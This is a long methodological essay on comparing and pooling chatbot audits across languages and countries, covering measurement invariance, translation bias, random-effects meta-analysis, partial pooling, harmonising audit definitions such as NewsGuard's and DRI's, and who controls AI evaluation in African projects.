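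PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science, has a routine for this. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), analysts first assume that each question has the same difficulty and discrimination everywhere. They treat each language within a country as a separate group and measure how badly the assumption fits that group. In simplified form, the measure is

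RMSD = √(Σ *f*(*θ*) × [observed(*θ*) − expected(*θ*)]²)

Here *θ* is ability and *f*(*θ*) is the share of the group's students who have that ability. The bracket is the difference between the share of those students who answered correctly and the share the model predicted. If a question is 20 percentage points harder than predicted for everyone in a group, its RMSD is 0.20.

The analysts begin with the worst cases and gradually lower the RMSD limit to 0.12. If a question exceeds the limit in a group, the analysts estimate a separate difficulty and discrimination for that group, as long as at least 250 of its students answered the question. Groups that deviate in the same direction can share the new values. If the RMSD is above 0.4, the analysts drop the question for that group.

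A question given separate values for one group no longer links that group to other countries, but it still helps measure the group's students. The OECD's *Annex A6. Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* reports that in 115 of 125 groups, over 85 per cent of the questions kept the common values. Any two of those groups that took the same questions were therefore linked by at least 70 per cent of them.

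This routine can also remove real weaknesses from the scores. Suppose schools in one country don't teach probability, and their students do far worse on a probability question than on the rest of the test. If the routine gives that question its own difficulty in that country, the weakness hardly lowers the country's score. An audit that treated its prompts this way would hide the outdated election rule that the chatbots gave in the Greek example.

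Sometimes too few common questions remain to compare countries' scores. In PISA 2018, Viet Nam's results fitted the model worse than any other group's. The OECD found that multiple-choice questions, as a set, seemed to be significantly easier for Vietnamese students. The OECD's *Viet Nam* (2019) therefore compares the country with others on topics such as bullying and truancy, but not on test scores. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, quotes the OECD's conclusion that Viet Nam's performance "cannot be validly reported on the same PISA scale".

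VietNamNet nevertheless reported scores from Viet Nam's education ministry that would have placed the country 13th out of 79 in reading, 24th in mathematics and fourth in science.

In 2022, the OECD was less strict. Viet Nam needed its own values for 34 of the 87 reading questions, but the OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I and II)* still places the country's reading score below the OECD average, though it advises caution in comparing that score with other countries' scores. For the 2025 round, the OECD warns that it may revise its judgements as new evidence on comparability emerges. The Australian Council for Educational Research managed the scaling for that round, so the limits of 0.12 and 0.4 may have changed.

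### The case for outside evidence

Some political scientists think that researchers give these tests too much authority. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, argue that an index should be judged mainly by its external linkages, meaning how well it correlates with the things theory predicts it should. Their example is emancipative values, an index of support for personal freedom and equal opportunities. They argue that people's answers to the questions in an index may not correlate with each other at all, even when the country averages correlate strongly with other national measures. Rudnev (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, published Welzel's complaint that the usual tests lead researchers to reject such indices as invalid.

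Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart took this further in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem with Misconceived Causes* (2021). *Against the Mainstream*, a later defence of that article, calls non-invariance an arithmetic artefact that appears when country averages differ on scales with fixed ends.

Suppose 50 per cent of people in one country agree with one statement and 35 per cent agree with another. The correlation between the two answers can't exceed 0.73. In a second country, 95 and 80 per cent agree. The correlation there can't exceed 0.46, because at most 5 per cent of people can disagree with both statements. The loadings could therefore differ between the countries even if everyone understood the statements the same way.

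Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that statisticians already have models for such data. These models assume a continuous attitude behind each answer and estimate how strong it must be before a person agrees. Item response models work in much the same way. This seems a good answer to the arithmetic argument, although *Against the Mainstream* mostly criticizes the standard form of the test. Good chatbots have fault rates near zero, so audit groups often have data of this kind and shouldn't run an ordinary factor analysis on pass-or-fail marks.

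The two sides also disagree about what an index is. Welzel and colleagues treat theirs as formative, meaning its parts define it, much as the prices of bread, rent and fuel define a cost-of-living index. Those prices don't have to rise together, whereas in a reflective index a single underlying attitude produces all the answers, so those answers should correlate. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative.

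The formative view suits an audit's fault rate better than it suits values. Voters need to know the registration deadline, the ID rules and the names of the candidates, and a chatbot can be good at one of these and bad at another, so weak correlations between prompts on these topics are no reason to reject the average. But the prompts must still ask the same things in each country, just as two cost-of-living indices are comparable only if "bread" refers to the same product in both. If the Greek version of a prompt asks about joining a party instead of registering to vote, the two fault rates no longer cover the same things. Groups therefore still need to check their translations, even if they can do without the factor model.

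Meuleman and colleagues also object that external linkages can't replace invariance tests, because correlating country scores with outside measures already assumes that the scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* that an index can be biased even when it correlates with other measures as expected.

This objection is especially serious for audits. Suppose a chatbot gives faulty answers 20 per cent of the time in each of four languages, and an auditor expects it to do worse in languages with less text online. Translation software also tends to be worse in those languages, and the clumsy prompts it produces add 0, 2, 5 and 9 percentage points to the four rates. The auditor gets 20, 22, 25 and 29 per cent, in the predicted order, and takes this as evidence that the audit works, even though all of the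 differences come from the translations.

Audits also cover too few languages to estimate such correlations precisely. With 90 countries, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.64. With the 14 languages in the European broadcasters' test, the interval would be −0.04 to 0.81.

### Averages over unequal questions

Other psychometricians deny that comparing averages requires invariance. A medical trial can report a drug's average effect even if the drug helps some patients more than others. In their view, researchers can likewise report the average difference between two countries over a fixed list of questions, even if the difference varies from question to question.

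They also criticise the usual repairs, which discount unusual questions on the assumption that most questions work alike and a few differ greatly. In school tests, they more often see deviations spread evenly in both directions. With fewer than about 20 questions, the data are unlikely to show which assumption is right. In the Greek example, leaving out the two unusual prompts of the ten halved the average gap from 12 points to 6.

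When there are more than two countries, removing different questions in each creates another problem, because different pairs of countries are then compared on different questions. The fault rates below are an extreme case. An asterisk marks a prompt that the analyst flagged in that language.

| | Dutch | Greek | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 50%* | 10% | 20% |
| Prompt 2 | 20% | 50%* | 10% |
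| Prompt 3 | 10% | 20% | 50%* |

If the analyst compares each pair only on the prompt that is sound in both languages, the chatbot does better in Dutch than in Greek, better in Greek than in Polish, and better in Polish than in Dutch. The average over all three prompts is 27 per cent in every language. A statistical model fitted to all the languages at once would give a consistent order, but different prompts would still link different pairs. This matters much less in PISA because its groups have so many questions in common.

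The critics still want evidence that the questions are equivalent, for example from translation checks, before researchers compare countries. They also want a reason based on content before anyone removes a question. This approach suits audits because the fault rate on a fixed list of prompts has a plain meaning. It also supports dropping the mistranslated Greek prompt while keeping the one that exposed an outdated rule.

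The average can still be biased, for example if Greek raters are stricter on every prompt, but an invariance test would probably miss that too.

### When the respondents are four chatbots

Random differences in how individuals react to a questionnaire mostly cancel out in a survey of many people, but not in an audit of a few chatbots. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, they add an error of about 0.3 points to the average of 1,000 people and 5 points to the average of four chatbots. Auditors can avoid this error by drawing conclusions only about the four chatbots they tested.

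*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance is not enough to compare averages when items have only two possible marks, such as pass and fail. Suppose an answer passes if its quality is above a certain threshold, and the average answer is one unit above it in both English and Greek. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 in English and 2 in Greek, 84 per cent of English answers pass but only 69 per cent of Greek answers do, although the average quality is the same.

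Whether this 15-point gap matters depends on where the extra variation comes from. If the chatbot is more erratic in Greek, Greek speakers do get more bad answers, but if the Greek raters are careless, the gap is a misleading measure of the chatbot. Having a second person mark some of the answers would help the group find out which.

Audits also compare individual products, such as Copilot in English and Copilot in Greek, but invariance tests were designed to compare groups. Sočan shows in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that, even when a test is invariant, two test-takers from different groups who get the same score can be expected to have the same ability only if the groups have equal averages and the test is equally reliable in both. Otherwise, a good score in a group that usually does badly is more likely to be partly luck. An audit can reduce this problem with more prompts and more runs,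 which make the scores more reliable.

### What to publish after a failed test

Comparing chatbots within each country usually gives the safest result to publish, because many of the biases cancel out. Groups can also combine these comparisons without putting the countries on a common scale. For example, if four chatbots were equally good and the results in six countries were independent, the same chatbot would come last in all six only once in 1,024 times. The results won't be fully independent when the groups share prompts, since one prompt may cause the same chatbot to do badly in every country. The biases also don't always cancel, as Mistral Large's change of rank in Spanish showed, so a group should check whether a second translation gives the same order.

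If the groups have to compare the countries, they can limit the comparison to the anchor items. In the dispute over emancipative values, for example, *The Index of Emancipative Values* concludes that the full index mixes different kinds of values, but that one part, "pro-choice values", can be validly compared across countries. Researchers who use only that part have to call it by its own name. Similarly, an audit whose anchors are all about deadlines can compare how well chatbots explain deadlines, but it shouldn't call the result a comparison of election information.

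A third option is to publish the gap with bounds. Suppose *D* is the measured gap, *SE* is its standard error, and *m* is the largest distortion that the group considers plausible in either direction. The bounds are then

*D* − *m* − 2 × *SE* and *D* + *m* + 2 × *SE*

In the Greek example, the gap was 9.4 points after the group dropped the mistranslated prompt, with a standard error of about 3.2. If unequal measurement could shift the gap by up to 2 points in either direction, the true gap is probably between 1 and 18 points. If it could shift the gap by up to 4, the range is −1 to 20, and the group can no longer say that the chatbots do worse in Greek. The group's conclusion holds as long as the shift is no more than 3 points, which is worth stating in the report. To choose a realistic value for *m*, the group can check how much its results changed when it used a second translation or when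 another team marked the same answers.

Those bounds apply only to the prompts in the audit. School assessments sometimes also treat differences between questions as a source of uncertainty. The gaps on the ten original Greek prompts had a standard deviation of at least 13.5 points, so the standard error of their average is at least 13.5 ÷ √10, or 4.3 points. If the prompts are treated as fixed, it is 3.1 points. A group that wants to draw conclusions about election questions in general should use the larger figure.

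Bounds can also show how much a result depends on the group's decisions. *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* does this for PISA's 2018 mathematics results by varying five decisions, including how to treat missing answers and questions that don't fit. An audit group could recalculate its gap with and without counting omissions as faults, and with and without each doubtful prompt, then publish the highest and lowest results. In the American election audit, the choice about omissions alone changed the gap between Spanish and English from 16 points to 6.

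If the bounds are so wide that almost any order of countries is possible, the groups should withhold the ranking. They should agree on the criteria for this beforehand, because otherwise a group whose country comes out badly will have a reason to call the data incomparable. They should still publish the answers and the national findings, since the language with the worst translations may also be one that chatbots handle badly. But Viet Nam's unofficial ranking shows that others can easily put such figures into a table, so each national report should state next to its fault rate that the rate can't be compared with other countries', and explain why.

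## How much to adapt locally and how much to pool

Local questions can reveal faults that shared ones miss, such as the chatbots' failure to mention Romania's hospital fires, but nobody can compare their results between countries. Marking each answer takes time, so a group has to decide how many local and shared questions to ask.

### Dividing 120 answers

Suppose each group can mark 120 answers, roughly what each European broadcaster managed. If the fault rate is about 45 per cent in two countries and the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

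√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of answers to shared questions in each country. The last column of the table supposes that the chatbots make some serious local mistake in 5 per cent of their answers to local questions, and gives the chance that the group sees it at least once.

| Shared answers | Local answers | Standard error of the difference, in points | Chance of seeing the local mistake |
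|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 6.4 | 0% |
| 90 | 30 | 7.4 | 79% |
| 60 | 60 | 9.1 | 95% |
| 30 | 90 | 12.8 | 99% |

The first 30 local answers add only one point to the standard error and give the group a good chance of finding the mistake. Going from 60 local answers to 90 adds almost four points and hardly improves that chance. For a mistake that turns up in only 1 per cent of local answers, the chance is 26 per cent with 30 answers and 60 per cent with 90, so a group looking for rare mistakes has more reason to favour local questions. It also has to ask about the right subject, which depends on what it knows about its country.

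Even if all 120 answers are shared, a gap between two countries must be at least about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance, as in the broadcasters' test. With 30 shared answers, it must be about 26 points. A coalition that mainly wants to compare pairs of countries should therefore collect more answers before debating how many should be shared.

Having more groups also helps. If ten groups each use 60 answers for shared questions, the difference between one country and the average of the other nine has a standard error of 6.8 points, nearly as low as when two groups share all their questions. A large coalition can therefore leave its members more room for their own questions, as long as it compares each country with the average of the others rather than with each one separately.

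The split between local and shared questions can change between rounds, because a local question can suggest a shared one that nobody had thought of at the start. For example, if the Greek group finds that chatbots give last year's registration rule, the other groups can check in the next round whether chatbots give outdated rules in their countries too.

### Agreeing beforehand or recoding afterwards

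Groups can make their data comparable before or after collecting them, and survey researchers call both harmonisation. *Ex-post harmonization of cross-national survey data* (Wysmułek, Tomescu-Dubrow and Kwak, 2021) compares the options to choral singing. Singers can rehearse together, a studio can adjust their recording before release, or someone can later blend recordings by choirs that never met. For audit groups, agreeing on questions and a marking guide is like rehearsing, and a coalition converting its members' marks to one scale before publishing is like the studio adjusting the recording.

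Combining published reports costs little and is the only option for most existing audits. But it can't recover distinctions that the original raters didn't record, and Wysmułek and colleagues report "surprisingly little agreement" on standards for this kind of work.

The Survey Data Recycling project is one of the largest attempts to pool national surveys. The second version of its database combines 3,329 surveys from 23 international projects, with about 4.4 million respondents in 156 countries between 1966 and 2017.

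*Survey Data Quality in Analyzing Harmonized Indicators of Protest Behavior* (Slomczynski, Tomescu-Dubrow and Wysmulek, 2021) shows how it works with 1,184 surveys from the first version. The World Values Survey asked people whether they had ever attended a lawful demonstration, while the European Social Survey asked about the past 12 months. The project turned both into the same yes-or-no variable and recorded the time span in a second variable. In surveys that asked about one year, an average of 8 per cent said they had demonstrated, compared with 17 per cent in surveys that asked about ten years or a lifetime. For signing petitions, the figures were 19 and 30 per cent. A researcher who merged the answers and ignored the time span could easily mistake a difference in the question for a difference in how much people protest.

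Some of the nine points may reflect real differences in protest, because the surveys with different time spans also covered different countries and years. Subtracting nine points from every lifetime figure would therefore be wrong. Data from countries that took part in both kinds of survey would give a better estimate of the effect of the wording.

The Survey Data Recycling project's current database has 50 harmonised variables and 74 that describe the original questions and the decisions made in recoding them, according to its *SDR Data Structure and Documentation*. An audit coalition could keep similar notes on, for example, whether each group counted omissions or turned on web search.

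Slomczynski and colleagues also scored the quality of each survey. A quarter of the surveys met all five of their standards for documentation, which included describing the sample and pretesting the questionnaire. Three quality scores together explained between 5 and 12 per cent of the variation in protest rates between surveys, but better scores did not consistently go with higher or lower rates. Surveys with fewer data-processing errors reported fewer demonstrators when the question covered the past year and more when it covered a longer period, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. A coalition should therefore expect that a careless audit could either exaggerate or understate the fault rate.

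Researchers can drop weak surveys, give them less weight, or include quality scores in the statistical model. Slomczynski and colleagues prefer the last option because it keeps all the data. Including the scores raised the correlation between interest in politics and attending demonstrations from 0.149 to 0.189, though they note that a change that size could easily be due to chance in a sample of about 500. Five or ten audits are too few to estimate the effect of quality, so a small coalition will usually have to set a minimum standard and leave out audits that fall below it.

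Such standards also affect which countries remain. The project accepted only surveys that were free to the public and documented in English, according to its page *International Survey Projects in SDR*. Under the same rule, a pooled fault rate would exclude every audit published only in a language other than English.

Where categories don't match, a coalition can record a range. Wysmułek and colleagues describe a scheme by Schneider for education levels that stores the lowest and highest level a vague answer could mean. If one group reports that 29 per cent of answers were "wrong or incomplete" without further detail, its rate of wrong answers is between 0 and 29 per cent. The range is wide, but entering 29 under "wrong answers" would claim much more than the report supports.

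### When one group answered easier questions

A coalition can also adjust for difficulty after the audits if the groups' questions overlap. Suppose a group joins late, asks only ten of the thirty shared questions, and finds faults in 25 per cent of the answers. If the other groups found faults in 15 per cent of answers to those same ten, the late group's country does 10 percentage points worse than average on them. Comparing its 25 per cent with the 45 per cent the others found on all thirty would make it look better than average.

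Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, make this adjustment with a statistical model:

score = overall average + language effect + test effect + AI model effect + error

They applied it to 1,364 published scores from 13 models and model variants on 11 collections of test questions. Haitian Creole appeared in only one of these collections, which was fairly easy. The language ranked among the ten best served by plain average, but 34th after the adjustment.

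The adjustment was possible because scores on the same test in other languages showed how easy it was. It also assumes that the test's difficulty relative to other tests is the same in Haitian Creole as in other languages. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a term for tests that are unusually hard in one language, but say they had too little data to do so. Neither the adjustment nor the extra term helps with purely local questions, which only one country's group has asked.

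### Three ways to count a refusal

Audits that measured "failure" differently are harder to combine. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells its data to AI developers, tested ten chatbots in seven languages shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025) gives these failure rates:

| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
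| Chinese | 51% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 39% |
| French | 34% |

The percentages fit a test of 300 answers per language. If so, the 12-point gap between Russian and English has a standard error of about 4 points and is probably not due to chance, while the German and English results differ by a single answer. Chatbots did better in Italian and French than in English, so the table doesn't support the general claim in NewsGuard's announcement that they spread misinformation "more readily in non-English languages".

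NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) also counts both false claims and "non-responses" as failures, so its rates don't measure misinformation alone. A chatbot that said nothing useful about a rumour in Russian failed just like one that repeated it. Without separate figures for false claims and non-responses in each language, readers can't tell how much each contributes to the gap between languages.

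The distinction can reverse a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) does give the component figures for its regular audit, and the last two rows below are calculated from them.

| Percentage of responses | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a false claim | 18 | 35 |
| Gave no real answer | 31 | 0 |
| Failed, counting both | 49 | 35 |
| False claims, leaving out non-responses | 26 | 35 |

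Under the definition from the seven-language test, the chatbots improved by 14 points in a year, but their rate of false claims almost doubled. In its anniversary press release, NewsGuard (2025) says that the "average fail rate doubles", which is true only of false claims. A coalition that combined the failure rate from one of these reports with the false-claim rate from the other would produce a trend that neither report supports.

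NewsGuard counts refusals as failures, but the European broadcasters left them out. This made little difference to the broadcasters' results, since the EBU counted only 17 refusals to 3,113 questions. It would have mattered a great deal if the chatbots had refused as often as the ones NewsGuard tested in August 2024. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin-based group that monitors elections, recommends that chatbots refuse election questions and send users to official sources.

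If all three groups published a category for each answer, such as "false", "refused" or "incomplete", someone else could recount them under one definition, but the questions would still differ. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its analysts start from a false claim that is spreading online and ask about it as a neutral user, as someone who already believes it, and as someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard defends the last two approaches as realistic because such users exist, and both are reasonable ways to test safeguards. The broadcasters instead chose questions that audiences commonly search for, so an average of the two audits would depend mainly on how many answers each contributed.

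NewsGuard's figures vary widely from one audit to the next. *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a failure rate of 62 per cent, up from 44 in the previous audit, and the English rate in the January test was back at 43. This swing of almost 20 points is larger than the gap between Russian and English. Part of it probably comes from changes in the claims, because NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28 per cent of the time in January 2026, down from 35 per cent. The claims were new and a chatbot had been added, so the drop is only weak evidence of improvement.

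### Combining elections without an average

Democracy Reporting International's (DRI) *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) tries to bring together several years of the organization's work, covering six national elections between 2023 and 2025 and the 2024 European Parliament elections in 15 countries. DRI calls it a "retrospective meta-analysis", a term that usually refers to a statistical combination of results, but for chatbots it is a written comparison and gives no pooled error rate.

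That was probably the right decision. In 2024, DRI asked chatbots about the European elections in ten languages and in the context of ten countries, and in 2025 it repeated the method for the German federal election. The products changed in between. Gemini and Copilot refused more election questions after DRI's first report, and by October 2025 they were answering them again. An average over both years would not describe any version of the chatbots that people had used.

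The written comparison keeps details that an average would lose. When asked in Turkish how to vote in the European elections, one chatbot explained how to vote in Turkey. Several chatbots told users in France that they could vote by post, which France doesn't allow in European elections. In both cases the chatbots confused one election with another, and a coalition could look for the same error elsewhere.

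But a synthesis in words can easily overstate a result. DRI's summary says that error rates were significantly higher in languages other than English. The main text supports this most directly for German, where misleading content was significantly more common than in English, and otherwise says that language played a major role. Readers can't check whether the wider claim holds for all ten languages, or how large the differences in error rates were.

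DRI adds up results where it counted the same thing each time. Across several elections, it reported 735 TikTok accounts that appeared to impersonate parties or candidates, and TikTok removed 78.9 per cent of them. DRI counted 323 such accounts in its report on Romania's 2025 election, so more than two-fifths of the total probably came from Romania. The removal rate may fairly describe TikTok's overall response, but it is less informative about how TikTok responds in a country with only a few reports.

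### What an average of five countries means

Suppose five groups have agreed on their questions and definitions, and each has marked 120 answers. They find fault rates of 30, 38, 45, 52 and 60 per cent, an average of 45 per cent.

The five countries' rates differ by more than chance would explain. With 120 answers from each country, chance alone would give the rates a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, but theirs is 11.7. A fixed-effect model therefore doesn't fit the data, because it assumes that all five countries have the same true rate. It would treat the groups' 600 answers as measuring one quantity and give the pooled rate a 95 per cent confidence interval of 41 to 49 per cent.

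A random-effects model allows each country its own true rate:

published rate = *μ* + *u* + *e*

*μ* is the average over all comparable countries, *u* is how far this country's true rate lies from *μ*, and *e* is chance. The standard deviation of *u* is called *τ*. To estimate it, the groups subtract the variance due to chance from the total variance of their rates:

*τ*² = 11.7² − 4.4² ≈ 137 − 20 = 117, so *τ* is about 10.8 points

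The 4.4 is the average for the five rates. The standard error of the average is √(137 ÷ 5), or 5.2 points. With only five countries, the confidence interval needs a multiplier of 2.78, from the *t* distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and runs from about 30 to 60 per cent.

This interval is still only about the average. A group in a sixth country will want to know what to expect there, and for that it needs a prediction interval:

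45 ± 2.78 × √(117 + 27) ≈ 45 ± 33

The true rate in the sixth country could plausibly be from about 12 to 78 per cent. Some statisticians would use 3 degrees of freedom, which gives a range of 7 to 83 per cent.

All three intervals are centred on 45, and published charts often don't show which kind they use. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012) point out in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* that the usual chart for combining medical studies looks the same whether the model estimates a single true effect or the average of many. They propose drawing the prediction interval as well.

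*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests also reporting the share of comparable studies in which a treatment would be expected to help or harm. The audit groups could likewise report the share of comparable countries expected to exceed a fault rate they care about. In the example, about a third would have a fault rate above 50 per cent, which is probably easier for a journalist to use than an interval from 12 to 78 per cent.

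These figures are rough. A medical paper, *Response to commentary on “pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia”*, defends omitting prediction intervals because, according to work it cites by Riley and Partlett, they are often poorly estimated from fewer than ten studies. That is a good reason not to take the exact limits seriously, but a weaker reason to publish only the narrower interval for the average, which readers are likely to take as the range for their own country. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* also urges caution, because a method's intervals can be right on average without each one being reliable.

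The calculation also depends on the five countries being a fair sample of the comparable ones. Audit groups tend to exist where there is money and a free press, so a sixth country without either may differ more than we would expect from *τ*.

*τ* also reflects more than how unequally chatbots treat countries, because *u* in the sum from the beginning includes the effects of question choice, translation, test conditions and rater severity as well as the chatbot's behaviour. If the group with 60 per cent simply marked more strictly than the others, the random-effects model would count its strictness as variation between countries. The wide interval would then fairly represent the uncertainty about the next group's published rate, but it would mislead readers about how much the chatbots' behaviour varies.

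When fault rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent, a plain interval can extend below 0 or above 100. The usual remedy is to calculate the interval using the logarithm of the odds and then convert it back to percentages, as *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of research on breathlessness, does. In the example, this changes the interval to 17–76 per cent. The review also follows a strict rule that audit groups might consider: do not pool results if the prediction interval is wider than 10 per cent. The interval for the five groups is far too wide to meet this rule.

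### Partial pooling

The groups can use the average to improve each country's own estimate. In partial pooling, the estimate is

*w* × own rate + (1 − *w*) × average

where *w* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *s*²), and *s* is the standard error of the country's own rate. The more a country's result could be due to chance, the closer its estimate moves to the average.

With 120 answers each, *w* is about 0.86, so the estimates change little. The lowest rate rises from 30 to 32 per cent, and the highest falls from 60 to 58. If a small group in another country marks only 15 answers and finds 9 faulty, also 60 per cent, its *w* is about 0.42 and its estimate falls to 51.

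Without other information about that country, 51 is a better guess than 60, because extreme results from small samples tend to be partly luck. Across many countries, partial pooling usually gives a smaller average error than using each result unadjusted. It also keeps small groups from filling the top and bottom of every table.

The groups with the fewest marked answers are often those with the least money, working in languages that chatbots may well handle worst. Partial pooling moves their results the most, and it moves bad results towards everyone else's. Someone who reads only the adjusted figures could conclude that a country has an ordinary problem, when its own answers suggested a serious one but the group lacked the time to mark more.

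The method assumes that the overall average is a sensible first guess for every country. Groups with reason to doubt this can use the average of similar countries instead, provided they choose those countries before seeing the results. If chatbots had fault rates of around 58 per cent in other languages with little text online, the small group's estimate would be about 59 per cent instead of 51. With only a few countries of each kind, the groups can't tell from the data which comparison is right. It is safest to print the group's own rate, with its number of answers, beside the adjusted one.

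### When to pool

Pooling is most useful for faults that are too rare for one group to study. If chatbots give the wrong election date in 1 per cent of answers everywhere, a group that collects 120 answers has a 30 per cent chance of seeing no errors. Ten such groups that pool their 1,200 answers would expect to find about 12, enough to show that the problem exists and is uncommon.

Pooling also works well for comparing chatbots. A group that marks 30 answers from each of two chatbots, with fault rates near 45 per cent, can't establish a lead of 10 points, because the difference has a standard error of 12.8 points. If twenty groups each subtract one chatbot's rate from the other's and then average the differences, the standard error falls to 2.9 points. Each group applies its own standard to both chatbots, so a strict group distorts the average difference much less than it would distort a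 pooled fault rate. The groups should still check whether the lead varies between countries, since an average lead of 10 points could include places where the order is reversed.

A pooled rate can hide a fault concentrated in one country. Suppose an audit collects 120 answers in each of five countries, and 12 answers in one country give the wrong election date while none do in the other four. The pooled error rate is 2 per cent, which looks like a minor defect everywhere, but voters in the affected country get the wrong date in 10 per cent of answers.

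Averaging over chatbots can hide as much as averaging over countries. NewsGuard published only the combined result of its regular audits until September 2025, when it released scores by name. It had argued that all the chatbots shared the same weaknesses, and that singling out the worst would distract from an industry-wide problem. That is a fair reason to report the average, but the average doesn't show people who use one chatbot whether theirs is among the better ones. In the broadcasters' test, the assistants' results ranged from 30 to 76 per cent.

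The average also depends on how the countries are weighted. The figure of 45 per cent weights all five equally. If half of all users lived in the country with a rate of 30 per cent, and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, the average user would face a rate of about 39 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the groups have to say whether they are averaging over countries or users.

A coalition that publishes a pooled figure could word it like this: "Across five countries, 45 per cent of answers were faulty, ranging from 30 per cent in Country A to 60 per cent in Country E. Other countries may lie well outside this range." A table next to it should show each country's rate, its number of answers, and what its raters counted as a fault. The coalition can also show how the average changes when it leaves out one country at a time. In this example, the average ranges from 41 to 49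 per cent.

The report should include results from local questions but leave them out of the average. If they appear only in an appendix or a separate national publication, readers will assume the shared questions were the whole audit. A short account of the worst local fault in each country, with the question and the answer, takes half a page and helps other groups decide whether to ask about it too.

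## Who sets the common standard

Groups have to agree on what counts as a fault before they can pool their results, and one group has to write the first draft of that definition. Its idea of harm can easily shape everyone else's audits.

Dias notes in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* that BBQ, a test of social bias, covers nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and gender, but not caste. A coalition could translate BBQ into flawless Hindi and conclude that a chatbot was as fair in India as elsewhere without testing for caste discrimination, which is common there. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about health in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated Western test may leave out questions that many Indian users have.

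The same answer can also do more damage in one country than in another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, mentions countries with weak controls on biological materials. An answer that looks low-risk elsewhere could be a real help to an attacker there. If such an answer counts as a minor fault under a shared marking guide, raters in those countries have to follow a rule they have good reason to think is wrong.

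A common standard also creates more work for some groups than for others. At the pace that Dorer estimates for the European Social Survey, three people reviewing a translation of thirty shared English prompts would spend a combined 18 to 22.5 hours on it. Marking the 120 answers from four chatbots, at two minutes each, takes another 4 hours. A group working in English has only the marking to do, so a group working in Kiswahili spends more than five times as long to produce the same number of marks, not counting the time to write the two draft translations. If the coalition changes the English wording late, the other groups have to redo some of this work.

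Adapting a test takes longer still. Making a version of BBQ for India took several steps before the team could test a model. Local evaluators went through BBQ's question templates and removed, changed or added some. Annotators checked that the new set was relevant, translators checked machine translations into seven languages, and the team devised new ways of scoring.

### Who designs a test and who can run it

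Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied how such work is divided. They looked at twelve African projects from November 2022 to December 2025 and asked four questions about each:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Power | Who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the computers, data, money and access to models? |
| Access | On what terms can the evaluators use these resources, and for how long? |
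| Adequacy | Is the test rigorous, and does it fit the place it is meant to describe? |
| Independence | Can the evaluators choose their targets, publish, and repeat the test without someone else's approval? |

Adan and colleagues divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. The projects fell into three patterns, depending on who held each.

In four projects, outsiders controlled the resources and all or most of the design, while Africans contributed data, labour or some of the tasks. Adan and colleagues call this "extractive collaboration". One project, a study from Barcelona, tested whether software for reading fetal ultrasound scans worked in African hospitals. Hospitals in five countries supplied scans of 120 patients, and the study credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images. All the analysis took place in Spain. It needed only one ordinary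 graphics card, so a shortage of computing power doesn't explain why African institutions had no documented part in it.

Five projects show "dependent innovation", in which African teams designed the work but couldn't run or continue it without resources that others controlled. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, translated two English tests into six African languages for its Uhura benchmark. It used free credits from OpenAI to run the tests, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI, whose models were among those tested. The team published its results independently, but it would have had to stop if the model companies had withdrawn access. Two of the five projects, a Kenyan critique of OpenAI's medical test HealthBench and a review of research on AI in African universities, ran no models.

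The last three projects had "constrained independence", meaning that African teams controlled the design and at least partly controlled the resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with about 20 hours of computing time, paid for by a foundation grant. A team at South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of over 115,000 labelled tweets in five languages, on its own computers and paid cloud services. The team had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label the tweets. Adan and colleagues rated only these two projects as highly independent.

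Design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

The boundary between the second and third patterns also depends on how they classified funding. They treat a foundation grant as controlled by the team that receives it, and credits from a technology company as partly controlled. But they classified Uhura and two other Masakhane benchmarks that used such credits as having no control over their resources, perhaps because these projects also depended on companies or partners in other ways. If all three had counted as having partial control, six projects would show constrained independence instead of three. The distinction between supplying data and designing a test depends much less on this choice.

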